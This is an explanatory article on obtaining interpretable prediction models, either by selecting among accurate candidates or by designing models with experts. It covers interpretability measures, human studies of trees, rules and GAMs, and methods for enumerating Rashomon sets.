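# Designing interpretable models versus selecting among interpretable candidates

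## Interpretable models and two ways of obtaining one

A prediction model is a rule that uses facts about a case to guess something unknown, such as whether a patient will have a seizure in the next day. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from past cases. A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works without a second model to explain it. This matters most where a wrong prediction can harm people's health or deprive them of their liberty, because somebody has to be able to spot the error.

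A team can get an interpretable model by selection or by design. In selection, it trains many models, keeps those that are accurate enough, and chooses the most interpretable of them. In design, it first works with domain experts, such as clinicians, to settle the model's inputs, concepts, form and constraints, and then fits the model within those choices. This difference in the order of work also determines which models the team can produce.

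### Training and testing

Training begins with cases whose outcomes the team already knows. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to those outcomes. The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. A useless model can still have high accuracy. If 5 patients in 100 have seizures, a model that predicts "no seizure" for everyone is 95% accurate. Medical researchers therefore tend to report the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, while guessing gives 0.5, as does predicting "no seizure" for everyone.

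Good results on the training cases prove little, since a flexible model can fit chance features of those cases as well as real patterns. A fairer test uses held-out data, which played no part in training. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how far off training results can be. They used data from 20,207 trauma patients to fit models predicting death within 28 days from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten noise variables. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. When they fitted models to small samples and tested them on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

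Collins and colleagues also advise against splitting a modest data set once at random. They prefer methods such as cross-validation, in which the team divides the data into groups, trains on all but one, tests on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has been used for testing. One of their reasons is that a single split tempts researchers to keep looking until they find a result they like. Comparing hundreds of models on the same held-out cases probably carries the same risk.

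### Three forms that people can read

A decision tree reaches its prediction by following a sequence of yes-or-no questions to a leaf. *The power of simplicity*, an article on simple decision rules, describes a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, though only about a quarter needed it. A chart of some 50 probabilities, used with a pocket calculator, did better, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand. Two researchers replaced it with a tree of three questions. The first is whether the electrocardiogram shows a certain anomaly. If it does, the patient goes to the coronary care unit. If not, the second question is whether chest pain is the chief complaint. If it isn't, the patient gets an ordinary bed. If it is, the last question is whether any of a few other factors is present, and the answer determines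 whether the patient goes to the unit or an ordinary bed.

A scoring system adds up small whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Intensive care doctors use one called 2HELPS2B to judge how likely a patient is to have a seizure. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules. A history of seizures adds one point, and so do isolated epileptic spikes on the brain recording. A patient with both has 2 points, which means a risk above 25% and at least 24 hours of monitoring. A patient with only the spikes has 1 point, a risk of about 12% and 12 hours of monitoring. With 0 points, the risk is under 5%. An algorithm produced the score from data, though it looks like something a doctor wrote on a card, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out.

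A generalized additive model (GAM) sums one curve per input, so that a reader can draw and inspect each input's effect separately:

> score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, f₁ to fₚ are the curves that the algorithm learns, and β₀ is a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed S-shaped function turns the score into a probability. For example, a diabetes model might have two inputs, age and glucose, and a constant of −2. If the age curve gives +0.5 for a patient and the glucose curve gives +1.5, the score is 0, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. A doctor who doubts the glucose part can look at that curve alone, because the patient's age does not alter it. The curves also distinguish a GAM from a plain linear model, in which every effect has to be a straight line. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives the example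 of reoffending, where the risk should fall with age and then level off. Unlike a plain linear model, a GAM can follow that shape.

None of these forms guarantees that anyone will understand the model. Räz (2024) notes in *ML interpretability* that a tree with no limit on its size can fit any finite data set perfectly, and nobody can understand a tree like that. Räz also argues that people understand the forms in different ways, a tree through the groups into which it divides the cases and an additive model through its separate curves. If that is right, no single property makes all of them interpretable, and each route needs a carefully chosen measure of interpretability.

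### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, and it may not match what the model does. One popular method, SHAP, gives each input a share of the credit for a single prediction. Such methods are attractive because they work on any model, including one too complicated to read (a "black box"). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study of 16 interpretable models, describes an interpretable model's explanation as the model's own logic, so there is no such mismatch.

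Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2019. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees 90% of the time, the people affected cannot tell whether theirs is among the 10% that are wrong. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too, which does not follow. COMPAS also needs more than 130 factors, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error. Three if-then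 rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well on data from one Florida county. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

The faithfulness part of this argument has since gained mathematical support. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers every function the black box could be, given what the user knows about it. Learning its prediction for one person rules out some of these functions. An explanation is called informative if it then narrows down how the remaining functions could behave on other cases. In this sense, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but informative for trees of small depth. Several other popular methods show the same pattern. Explanations of single predictions therefore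 support sound conclusions mainly where the user already knows that the model is simple or stable. The proofs concern tabular data (rows of cases, columns of inputs), and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations may still be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

In the 2025 paper, Rudin narrows the claim about accuracy mostly to tabular problems with noisy outcomes and grants that very complex networks dominate vision and language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, still organizes the field around Rudin's distinction but adds that a team has to test the accuracy claim in each case.

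### The two routes as optimization problems

Selection solves this problem:

> maximize I(M) over M in {M₁, …, Mₙ}, subject to A(M) ≥ A* − ε

M₁ to Mₙ are the candidates, that is, the n models the team has trained. I(M) is a score for how well people understand model M. A(M) is the model's performance on held-out data, A* is the best performance among the candidates, and ε is the tolerance, which says how much worse than the best a candidate may be and still stay in. If the best candidate has an AUC of 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.01, every candidate at 0.79 or above stays in, and from there on only I(M) counts. (The survivors are a sample from what researchers call the Rashomon set, all models of a given kind within the tolerance of the best.)

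The formula simplifies the method that Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) use in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They maximize p(X|M) · p(M), where p(X|M) expresses how well model M fits the data X, and p(M) expresses how interpretable people find M. They give p(X|M) the same value for every model above an accuracy threshold, so p(M) alone determines the choice among those models. Because training another model takes far fewer resources than testing one on people, they train first and then test only a few of the models that pass the threshold.

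Design solves a different problem:

> maximize A(f(g(x)), y) over f in F and g in G

Here x stands for the raw inputs and y for the true outcome. The function g turns the raw inputs into concepts, which are properties people have names for, and f turns the concepts into a prediction. A again measures performance, now by comparing predictions with y. F is the set of prediction rules that the team and its experts accept as readable, for instance all trees with at most eight leaves. G is the set of concept definitions they accept. If the raw inputs already mean something to people, g can leave them unchanged. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) express these restrictions by requiring that f be interpretable and that g be both interpretable and intuitive, meaning that its concepts match ones the user already has.

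Other researchers describe the same idea more generally. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat enforcing interpretability as ordinary training restricted to a set of interpretable models, so they can reason about its effect on accuracy without defining interpretability. Rudin, Chen and colleagues allow for preferences as well as strict limits. They minimize the average error plus a constant C times a penalty, subject to any hard constraints the domain requires. If the penalty is the number of leaves in a decision tree and C is 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

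The more important difference between design and selection is where the set of models comes from. Selection takes the set as fixed once training ends, whereas in design the experts' decisions about F and G determine it. Design can also look like selection with the goal and the constraint swapped, but the swap by itself would not matter much. Over the same set, the most interpretable model above an accuracy bar and the most accurate model above an interpretability bar are both among the models that no other beats on both accuracy and interpretability.

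With either formula, an algorithm may fail to find the best model in the set. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare two trees for the same small benchmark. CART, a method from 1984 that doesn't revise bad splits, produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.4% test accuracy. A newer method that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size produced one with 9 leaves and 73.2% test accuracy. A team that had only the CART tree might have wrongly concluded that trees did not suit the problem.

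### What each route can and cannot change

Lage and Doshi-Velez discuss health records whose raw inputs are very detailed codes. There are separate codes for taking lorazepam, taking alprazolam (both drugs for anxiety), a diagnosis of generalized anxiety, and "other insomnia". A clinician thinks in broader terms and would say that the patient has anxiety. Suppose a clinic trains 200 small trees on the raw codes to predict how its psychiatric patients will fare.

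With selection, the clinic can pick the shortest of the 200 trees, or the one its staff use most easily. It might well find a good tree that nobody would have thought to specify. But if all 200 ask only about single codes, selection cannot produce the concept "has anxiety". A tree could imitate it by asking about lorazepam, then alprazolam, then the diagnosis, but that takes three questions for one idea, and the clinic can select such a tree only if it is already among the 200. Training more trees on the same codes makes it more likely that one will imitate the concept this way, but it does not give the clinic "has anxiety" as a single input.

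If the clinic designs the model, it can add that input. In Lage and Doshi-Velez's scheme, a concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if any code on the list appears in their record. The clinician accepts lorazepam for the anxiety list and rejects "other insomnia", even though including the insomnia code might make the concept a better predictor. A patient whose record shows only lorazepam then counts as having anxiety, while one with only the insomnia code does not. The final model can give "has anxiety" a single weight, and the clinician can check the list behind it.

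Design cannot recover information missing from the records, and any signal in the insomnia code is lost unless the experts include it elsewhere in the model. Design also takes expert time, and a clinician's approval of each ingredient is weak evidence that the nurses who use the finished model will follow it. Selection can provide direct evidence if its measure of interpretability comes from tests with those nurses.

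A clinic can design the concepts first and then train 200 trees on them. In practice the two routes often mix, mainly when experts choose among fitted models or revise one.

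## Choosing a measure of interpretability for each route

The team has to choose how to score a model's interpretability, I(M), and how to decide which rules and concepts are readable enough for F and G, because the formulas for the two routes do not specify either. The first step is to write down who must understand the model and what they must do with it.

### Who must understand the model, and for what

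Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists. They sort the people involved with a model into builders, breakers (who look for its faults) and consumers (who use its output). In their account, these groups negotiate what counts as interpretable, from initial planning to deployment. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, compares models with charts. Only some audiences know how to read a given kind of chart, and a model likewise has to suit its audience and the problem they need to solve.

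In the psychiatric clinic described earlier, a nurse might use the model to decide within a minute whether a patient needs a follow-up call, which requires the reasons for one prediction. A psychiatrist who checks the model before the clinic adopts it has to read all of it, because bad reasons could be anywhere in it. A researcher who wants to learn what predicts relapse also needs the whole model, but can spend days on it.

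In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hypothesize, for others to test, that several factors might change what people need from an explanation. These include whether the user wants general patterns or the reasons for one decision, how much time the user has, and how much the user knows about the subject. Experts, for example, may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one, which goes against the habit of preferring the smallest model.

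A usable requirement for the clinic might be that a ward nurse can work out the model's prediction for one patient on paper in 30 seconds, and get it right nine times out of ten. Unlike "the model should be interpretable", this requirement specifies a reader, a task and a standard, and somebody can test it.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide measures into three levels according to how close they come to real use. At the most demanding level, called application-grounded, real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers test whether doctors diagnose patients better with the model's help. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose measuring how much an explanation written by a person would have helped. This level gives the strongest evidence, but it takes time from people who have little to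 spare.

At the human-grounded level, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations. In a simulation task, they use the model to work out what it will predict for a given case, whether or not that prediction is true. In a counterfactual task, they work out what would have to change about the case to change the prediction. Sankaran cautions that being able to simulate a model doesn't show how much effort it takes or whether the predictions are accurate. Researchers therefore often record time as well as correct answers. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people infer a decision tree's next move in situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers record their answers, their response times and, after four trials, their trust in the tree. Because everyone sees the same tree, this design can show whether people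 understand that tree but not how it ranks against others.

At the functionally-grounded level, the researcher computes a proxy measure, such as the number of leaves in a tree, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the proxy or the type of model, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. A team that counts leaves is in effect relying on somebody else's experiment, and should check that it involved similar readers and a similar task.

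*Clarity* (2026) proposes a computed score for neural networks that predict from named concepts, and includes an experiment of this kind to validate it. The researchers showed people a model's most active concepts, at most 70, colored by whether they supported or opposed the prediction. People then judged from the concepts alone whether the model was correct. This task is close to what a breaker does, and rather far from what the clinic's nurses would do.

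### Common proxies, computed for one tree

For trees, the usual proxies are the number of leaves and the length of the paths. For linear models and scoring systems, researchers count the inputs with nonzero weights. For sets of if-then rules, they count the rules, the terms in each rule, and the overlap (how often more than one rule applies to the same case). For GAMs, they measure how complicated the curves look.

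Suppose the clinic has this tree for predicting relapse, with invented numbers for 100 patients:

> 1. Does the patient have anxiety? If no, low risk (60 patients). If yes, go to 2.
> 2. Has the patient had a hospital stay in the past year? If yes, high risk (16 patients). If no, go to 3.
> 3. Is the patient over 65? If yes, high risk (8 patients). If no, go to 4.
> 4. Is the patient under 25? If yes, high risk (6 patients). If no, low risk (10 patients).

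| Proxy | Value | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 5 | Count the endpoints |
| Depth | 4 | Most questions any patient needs |
| Average path length | 1.8 | (60×1 + 16×2 + 8×3 + 6×4 + 10×4) / 100 |
| Distinct inputs in the tree | 3 | Anxiety, hospital stay, age |
| Average distinct inputs per patient | 1.64 | As for path length, but age counts once |

*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats the number of leaves as a measure of the whole tree, and depth as an upper limit on the number of conditions a reader has to check for one case. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the average number of different inputs needed to explain the classification of a case, which is similar to the measure in the last row.

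The overlap here is zero, because each patient is in exactly one leaf. But the clinic could write the same model as three rules. A patient is at high risk if they have anxiety and a recent hospital stay, have anxiety and are over 65, or have anxiety and are under 25. Everyone else is at low risk. If 6 of the 16 patients with a recent stay are also over 65 or under 25, two rules apply to those 6, so the overlap rises from 0 to 6 patients in 100 even though the predictions are the same.

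Proxies can also rank two models in opposite orders. A rival tree that uses exactly two questions for every patient has 4 leaves and a depth of 2, so it beats the first tree on both counts. But its average path length is 2, which is longer than the first tree's. The psychiatrist who has to read the whole tree would probably prefer the rival, while a nurse who handles one patient after another might do better with the first tree. *ConceptTree* (2026) reports a similar disagreement in models that control a robot arm. Linear models with few nonzero weights overall still used many concepts for each prediction, whereas a few concepts explained most of a tree's path to a decision.

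Comparing different forms of model is harder still. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases). Similarly, leaf counts can't be used to compare a tree with a GAM, because a GAM has no leaves. If the clinic's candidates include both, it will need to test them on people or choose one form first.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

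Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran one of the more careful experiments on this question in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They studied decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. An algorithm that learns a decision set can penalize several kinds of complexity, but each penalty may reduce accuracy, so it helps to know which kinds affect readers.

The researchers varied three properties of the decision sets. The first was size, with 2, 5 or 10 rules and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's conclusion. The second was the number of new concepts, which they call cognitive chunks. These are combinations of inputs that can recur in the rules. There were 1, 3 or 5 of them, either defined separately under a name or written out in full inside the rules. The third was how many times the inputs describing the case appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5. The researchers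 wrote one decision set by hand for each combination of levels.

Participants did three tasks with every decision set. They worked out its recommendation for a case (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation agreed with it (verification), and decided whether changing one fact about the case would change whether a recommendation was correct (counterfactual). Lage and colleagues ran all three tasks in two domains with the same logical structure. In one, the model recommended meals for aliens, and in the other, medicines. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or drugs.

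Each combination of complexity type and domain was a separate experiment with 150 people recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 900 recruits, only 367 met the inclusion criteria, mainly by answering a full set of practice questions correctly. The results therefore describe people who already had some skill with logical rules.

New concepts slowed people most. Going from the fewest new concepts to the most added around 20 seconds to a response, or about 6 seconds per concept in both domains. Greater size added around 10 seconds, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. Repetition added a few seconds at most, and the effect was not significant in either. The ordering was the same across tasks and domains. People answered counterfactual questions less accurately than simulation questions, and usually more slowly.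 None of the three kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told people to prioritize accuracy over speed.

These results suggest that researchers were wrong to focus on penalizing overlap between rules, which amounts to repetition, as Lage and colleagues point out earlier work on decision sets had done. They recommend paying more attention to length and to how a model introduces new concepts. They also found that people's ratings of difficulty followed their response times. Ratings are easier to collect, but the two measures may agree only because the study used a marketplace where working faster means earning more per hour.

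Lage and colleagues unexpectedly found that people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out. This is awkward for design, which relies mainly on named concepts such as the clinic's "has anxiety". But these readers had never seen the concepts before and had to look up each definition, whereas a psychiatrist already knows what anxiety means. The study leaves open whether familiar concepts would also slow people down, so for now the finding counts against inventing concepts more than against using the ones experts already have.

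### Human studies of trees, rules and curves

The evidence on model size is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people found longer models harder to simulate, and three studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the domains it studied they preferred longer ones. These results may be compatible, because a long rule takes longer to apply but can also seem better supported, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed about experts and larger models. A team could therefore rank the same models in opposite orders depending on whether it asks people which model is more convincing or measures how fast they can use each one.

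*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 69 people, 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees were small, with 3 to 11 leaves, and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and fish. When people rated how hard 11 of the trees were to understand, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. When people had to use a tree to answer a question, however, the depth of the leaf they needed to reach mattered most. The number of leaves mattered more for tasks that required scanning much of the tree, such as finding an unusual property of a class. These results support using the number of leaves as a proxy for the clinic's psychiatrist and path length as one for its nurses.

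Piltaver and colleagues also compared versions of a tree with meaningful and meaningless names. On a scale from −3 to 3, people favored the meaningful names by 1.54 on average, and favored a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92. The preference for meaningful names was nearly as strong as the preference for the smaller tree. None of the proxies in the table above would measure the difference in names, because replacing "has anxiety" with "variable 17" doesn't change any of the counts.

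For GAMs, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked for a proxy that predicts how much mental effort a curve takes to read. They recruited 83 people online and kept the 57 who got every question right on a short test of reading line graphs. These people rated 144 curves from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high effort). The best of five proxies was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve switches from rising to falling or the reverse. It explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings, using this formula:

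> predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because of the logarithm (ln), each further kink adds less predicted effort than the one before. Going from 1 kink to 2 adds 0.56 points, while going from 11 to 12 adds 0.11. If the clinic fitted a GAM in which risk falls with age and then rises, the age curve would have one kink and a predicted effort of 2.68. Kruschel and colleagues give the example of three GAMs whose curves for the same input have 6, 4 and 50 kinks, for predicted efforts of 4.40, 3.94 and 7.14. They would choose between the first two on performance and suspect that the third is too complex to use.

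That advice fits their error figures. The formula is off by 0.48 points on average, slightly more than the 0.46-point gap between the curves with 6 and 4 kinks. So it can pick out a very jagged curve but cannot reliably order two fairly smooth ones. The 86.4% figure probably overstates how well the formula would order a team's own candidates, because the researchers deliberately chose curves across the full range of complexity, and a team's candidates may be much more alike.

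*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a kind of GAM that can give one input several curves to show how it interacts with other inputs. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. The usual alternative shows each pair of interacting inputs as a heatmap. In the paper's online study, 25 people answered 54% of questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning scored 65.4% and 30.8%, so they had no advantage with the heatmaps. The study did not balance the order of the two formats or the data sets, so practice may account for some of the gap. Both models belong to a family that researchers routinely call interpretable, but participants got almost half the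 questions wrong even with the curves.

### Ranking whole models and judging their parts

Selection and design need different kinds of measure. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which compared the two routes.

In selection, the interpretability score alone decides between the candidates that pass the accuracy threshold. It has to be a single number for the whole model, on the same scale for every candidate, and it has to separate models that may be quite similar. It does not have to explain why one model beats another. (The 2018 method of Lage, Ross and colleagues, for instance, uses response time.)

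Similar models are the hardest to rank by interpretability. When Kruschel and colleagues showed people two curves and asked which took more effort, a simple proxy, the number of kinks, agreed with the person's choice 75.4% of the time, disagreed 15.6% of the time, and tied in the rest. Average human ratings agreed only slightly more often, at 80.3%, so much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. It seems sensible to use a proxy to discard the clearly worse candidates and then test the few that remain on the intended readers. If the readers can't separate them either, the team can treat them as tied and choose the most accurate.

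A score that ranks models well may not help repair one. Suppose the clinic's five-leaf tree ranks first, but its second question has its answers swapped, so the tree labels patients with a recent hospital stay "low risk". Every number in the table would stay the same, and nurses would simulate the tree as quickly and correctly as before, but a psychiatrist who looked at that leaf would object immediately.

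Sankaran recounts a similar case with a real model for pneumonia patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, yet it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. No simulation task would have exposed this. Lage and colleagues used aliens in their experiment to keep out people's prior knowledge, which makes the comparison between models fair but also prevents people from noticing when part of a model contradicts what they know.

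A bad score also doesn't show where the problem is. If nurses get a tree wrong 40% of the time, the cause might be an obscure name, a badly placed question or too many leaves. A leaf count gives a better hint, since a tree with 30 leaves plainly needs pruning, but the team can't tell from the count which leaves the clinicians could do without.

Design therefore depends on judgments about a model's parts. The team has to judge whether "has anxiety" means something to the people who will use the model, and whether the model's version of it agrees with theirs, which is what concept accuracy measures. They also have to judge whether it is plausible that risk rises after a hospital stay, and whether 65 marks a real change or is just where the algorithm happened to split. If an answer is no, the team can, for example, edit the list of codes behind a concept, force a curve to rise or move a threshold.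 There is some evidence that such details affect acceptance. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* cites a 2001 study in which experts found rules more acceptable when the rules respected monotonicity constraints, meaning that an input could push the prediction only in the expected direction.

Judging concepts one at a time does not show whether the whole model is interpretable. Suppose a panel of psychiatrists individually reviews 20 concepts for a decision set and approves them all, since each is meaningful and has a plausible effect. At the 6 seconds per concept that Lage and colleagues measured, a nurse would need almost two minutes longer with all 20 than with one. This is a rough extrapolation, because they tested no more than five concepts and used unfamiliar ones, but a nurse with a 30-second limit could not spare anything close to that. Approved concepts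 can also share codes, so that one prescription for lorazepam changes two inputs at once, and reviewers would not see this by looking at either concept alone.

GAMs have the same problem. If a GAM had thirty curves with one kink each, every curve would get a predicted effort of 2.68, which is low, but somebody would still have to read thirty values and add them up. Kruschel and colleagues state that their formula covers only single curves.

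So design also needs an acceptance test on the finished model, with readers who were not on the panel. The clinic's requirement about nurses would work, provided the team sets it before fitting the model. Because the test is pass or fail, it does not have to separate similar models, but it does need enough answers to estimate the success rate precisely. If nurses get 18 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate is about 68% to 99%, and if they get 180 out of 200 right, it is about 85% to 94%. Both intervals assume that the answers are independent, and several answers from the same nurse are not.

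Selection should have such a test too, since the best of 200 trees may still be one that nurses cannot follow. If a selected tree fails, the team can try the next candidate or train more. If a designed model fails, the team has to find out which part to change, so the test could have nurses mark their answer to each question in the tree as well as the final prediction. A cluster of mistakes at "Any hospital stay in the past year?" might show that some nurses count emergency visits and others don't, which the team could fix by rewording the question.

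## Building a set of accurate candidates

Selecting among accurate candidates is worthwhile only if they differ from one another, and on many data sets they do. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and describe it very differently in court.

Breiman's simplest example is a linear regression that may use only 5 of 30 available inputs, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Analysts usually report the choice with the lowest error, but many others usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such equations as an illustration. Only one input appears in more than one of them, so each equation implies a different set of important inputs.

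Breiman found the same with other kinds of model. Removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman treated this mainly as a warning against drawing conclusions from any one model. As one remedy, he suggests averaging many competing models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate but produces a combined model that nobody can read. Selection also relies on many models being about equally accurate, because a team can then choose among them on other grounds and lose little accuracy.

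The effect is probably weaker on some problems than on others. Rudin expects it mainly where outcomes are noisy, meaning that two cases with the same inputs can turn out differently, as with relapse or loan default. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not noisy in this sense. (Noise also plays a part in a theory of why simple models are often accurate.)

### The Rashomon set in numbers

The Rashomon set makes "about equally good" precise. For decision trees, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define it through a score that adds a penalty for size to the training errors. Lower scores are better. If the score counts whole errors, the definition is:

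> Obj(t) = errors(t) + γ × leaves(t)
>
> R = all trees t in T with Obj(t) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(t*)

T contains every tree up to a chosen depth, t* is the tree with the lowest score, γ is the penalty per leaf, and ε is the tolerance.

Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and the penalty is 10 per leaf. The best tree has 4 leaves and makes 200 errors, so it scores 200 + 40 = 240. A tolerance of 5% admits every tree that scores at most 1.05 × 240 = 252.

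| Tree | Leaves | Errors | Score | In the set? | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 4 | 200 | 240 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Smaller | 3 | 221 | 251 | Yes | 77.9% |
| Smaller, slightly worse | 3 | 225 | 255 | No | 77.5% |
| Larger | 6 | 190 | 250 | Yes | 81.0% |

The 5% tolerance applies to the score, so it allows 12 extra points, which can come from errors or leaves. A 3-leaf tree has a size penalty 10 points lower, so it can make up to 222 errors and still be in the set. As a result, accuracies within the set differ by more than three percentage points, and the tree with the best score is not the most accurate.

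The selection formula given at the start compares candidates only on held-out performance. The score here instead uses training errors and adds a leaf penalty, so a proxy for interpretability affects which trees count as accurate. If the clinic wanted candidates within one percentage point of the most accurate tree, it would have to reject the 3-leaf tree with 221 errors. A team using these methods should therefore measure the candidates again on held-out cases before treating them as equally accurate.

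The set can also offer less choice than its number of trees suggests. Suppose we add a question to the best tree, with both answers leading to the same prediction. The new tree has 5 leaves and 200 errors, so it scores 250 and is included in the set, although it makes exactly the same predictions as the best tree.

### Random restarts

The easiest way to collect candidates is to run an ordinary learning algorithm many times with different settings and discard the models that fall below the accuracy threshold. Lage and colleagues did this in their 2018 study, training 500 trees on each of three data sets. For each tree they drew four settings at random: the maximum depth (1 to 7), the minimum number of cases in a leaf (1, 10 or 100), the number of inputs the algorithm could consider at each split, and whether it took the best split or a random one. The first two settings were meant to encourage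 simple trees, and the other two to make the trees differ. They then pruned leaves that did not improve accuracy on validation data.

Trees could reach 83% accuracy on census data and 100% on data about poisonous mushrooms, so the researchers set the minimum accuracy at 80% and 95% to let a variety of trees pass. On an artificial data set, they set it slightly above what the simple explanation could achieve, to avoid learning the same simple tree repeatedly. That makes sense in an experiment that needs variety, but a clinic would probably want the simple tree.

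Restarts work with any kind of model and need no special software. Their weakness is that the team can't tell what it has missed.

### Listing every good tree

Xin and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every tree in the Rashomon set. It cannot do this by checking trees one at a time, because even ten yes-or-no inputs and a maximum depth of 4 allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees.

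TreeFARMS first finds the best tree, which sets the threshold. It then builds trees piece by piece and calculates the lowest score each unfinished tree could get if its unfinished parts made no errors. If that score is above the threshold, TreeFARMS discards every tree that begins this way. In the example above, suppose an unfinished tree has three leaves so far and its one finished leaf gets 225 cases wrong. Its score cannot fall below 225 + 30 = 255, so no way of completing it can meet the threshold of 252.

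A second rule makes the estimate less optimistic. If six of ten patients with identical inputs relapsed, a tree has to give all ten the same prediction and will get at least four wrong. TreeFARMS adds these unavoidable errors to the score of the unfinished parts.

Having the complete set let Xin and colleagues check how much of it other methods find. On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. A Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones in the same time. Methods that retrain on random subsets of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not in the set. The comparison did not include random restarts with varied settings, but they probably miss most of the set too.

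This matters less for selection than it might seem, because nobody can test 100 million trees on nurses. But a computer can rank them by a proxy measure, such as average path length. With the complete set, the clinic can be sure it has found the accurate tree with the shortest average path, whereas with 500 restarts it has only the shortest among the trees those restarts found.

The team has to choose the tolerance before TreeFARMS runs, and a poor choice can produce too many trees to hold in memory. On data from the COMPAS reoffending tool, a tolerance of 15% with a small leaf penalty gave 10¹² trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm, SORTeD, that produces the trees in order, best score first, so the team doesn't have to guess a tolerance in advance. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a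 split and combines them as needed. If the two best subtrees on the left score 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right score 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination scores 0.20 and the next best 0.42. A team can stop after the first 10,000 trees, or whenever it runs out of time, and still have the trees with the best scores. In the paper's tests, SORTeD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

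However, the trees are ordered by errors and leaves, so stopping early could miss one that nurses find especially easy for some other reason.

### Sampling around the best GAM

A GAM's curves can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so there are infinitely many good GAMs and nobody can list them all. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the region that the good ones occupy and then draw models from it.

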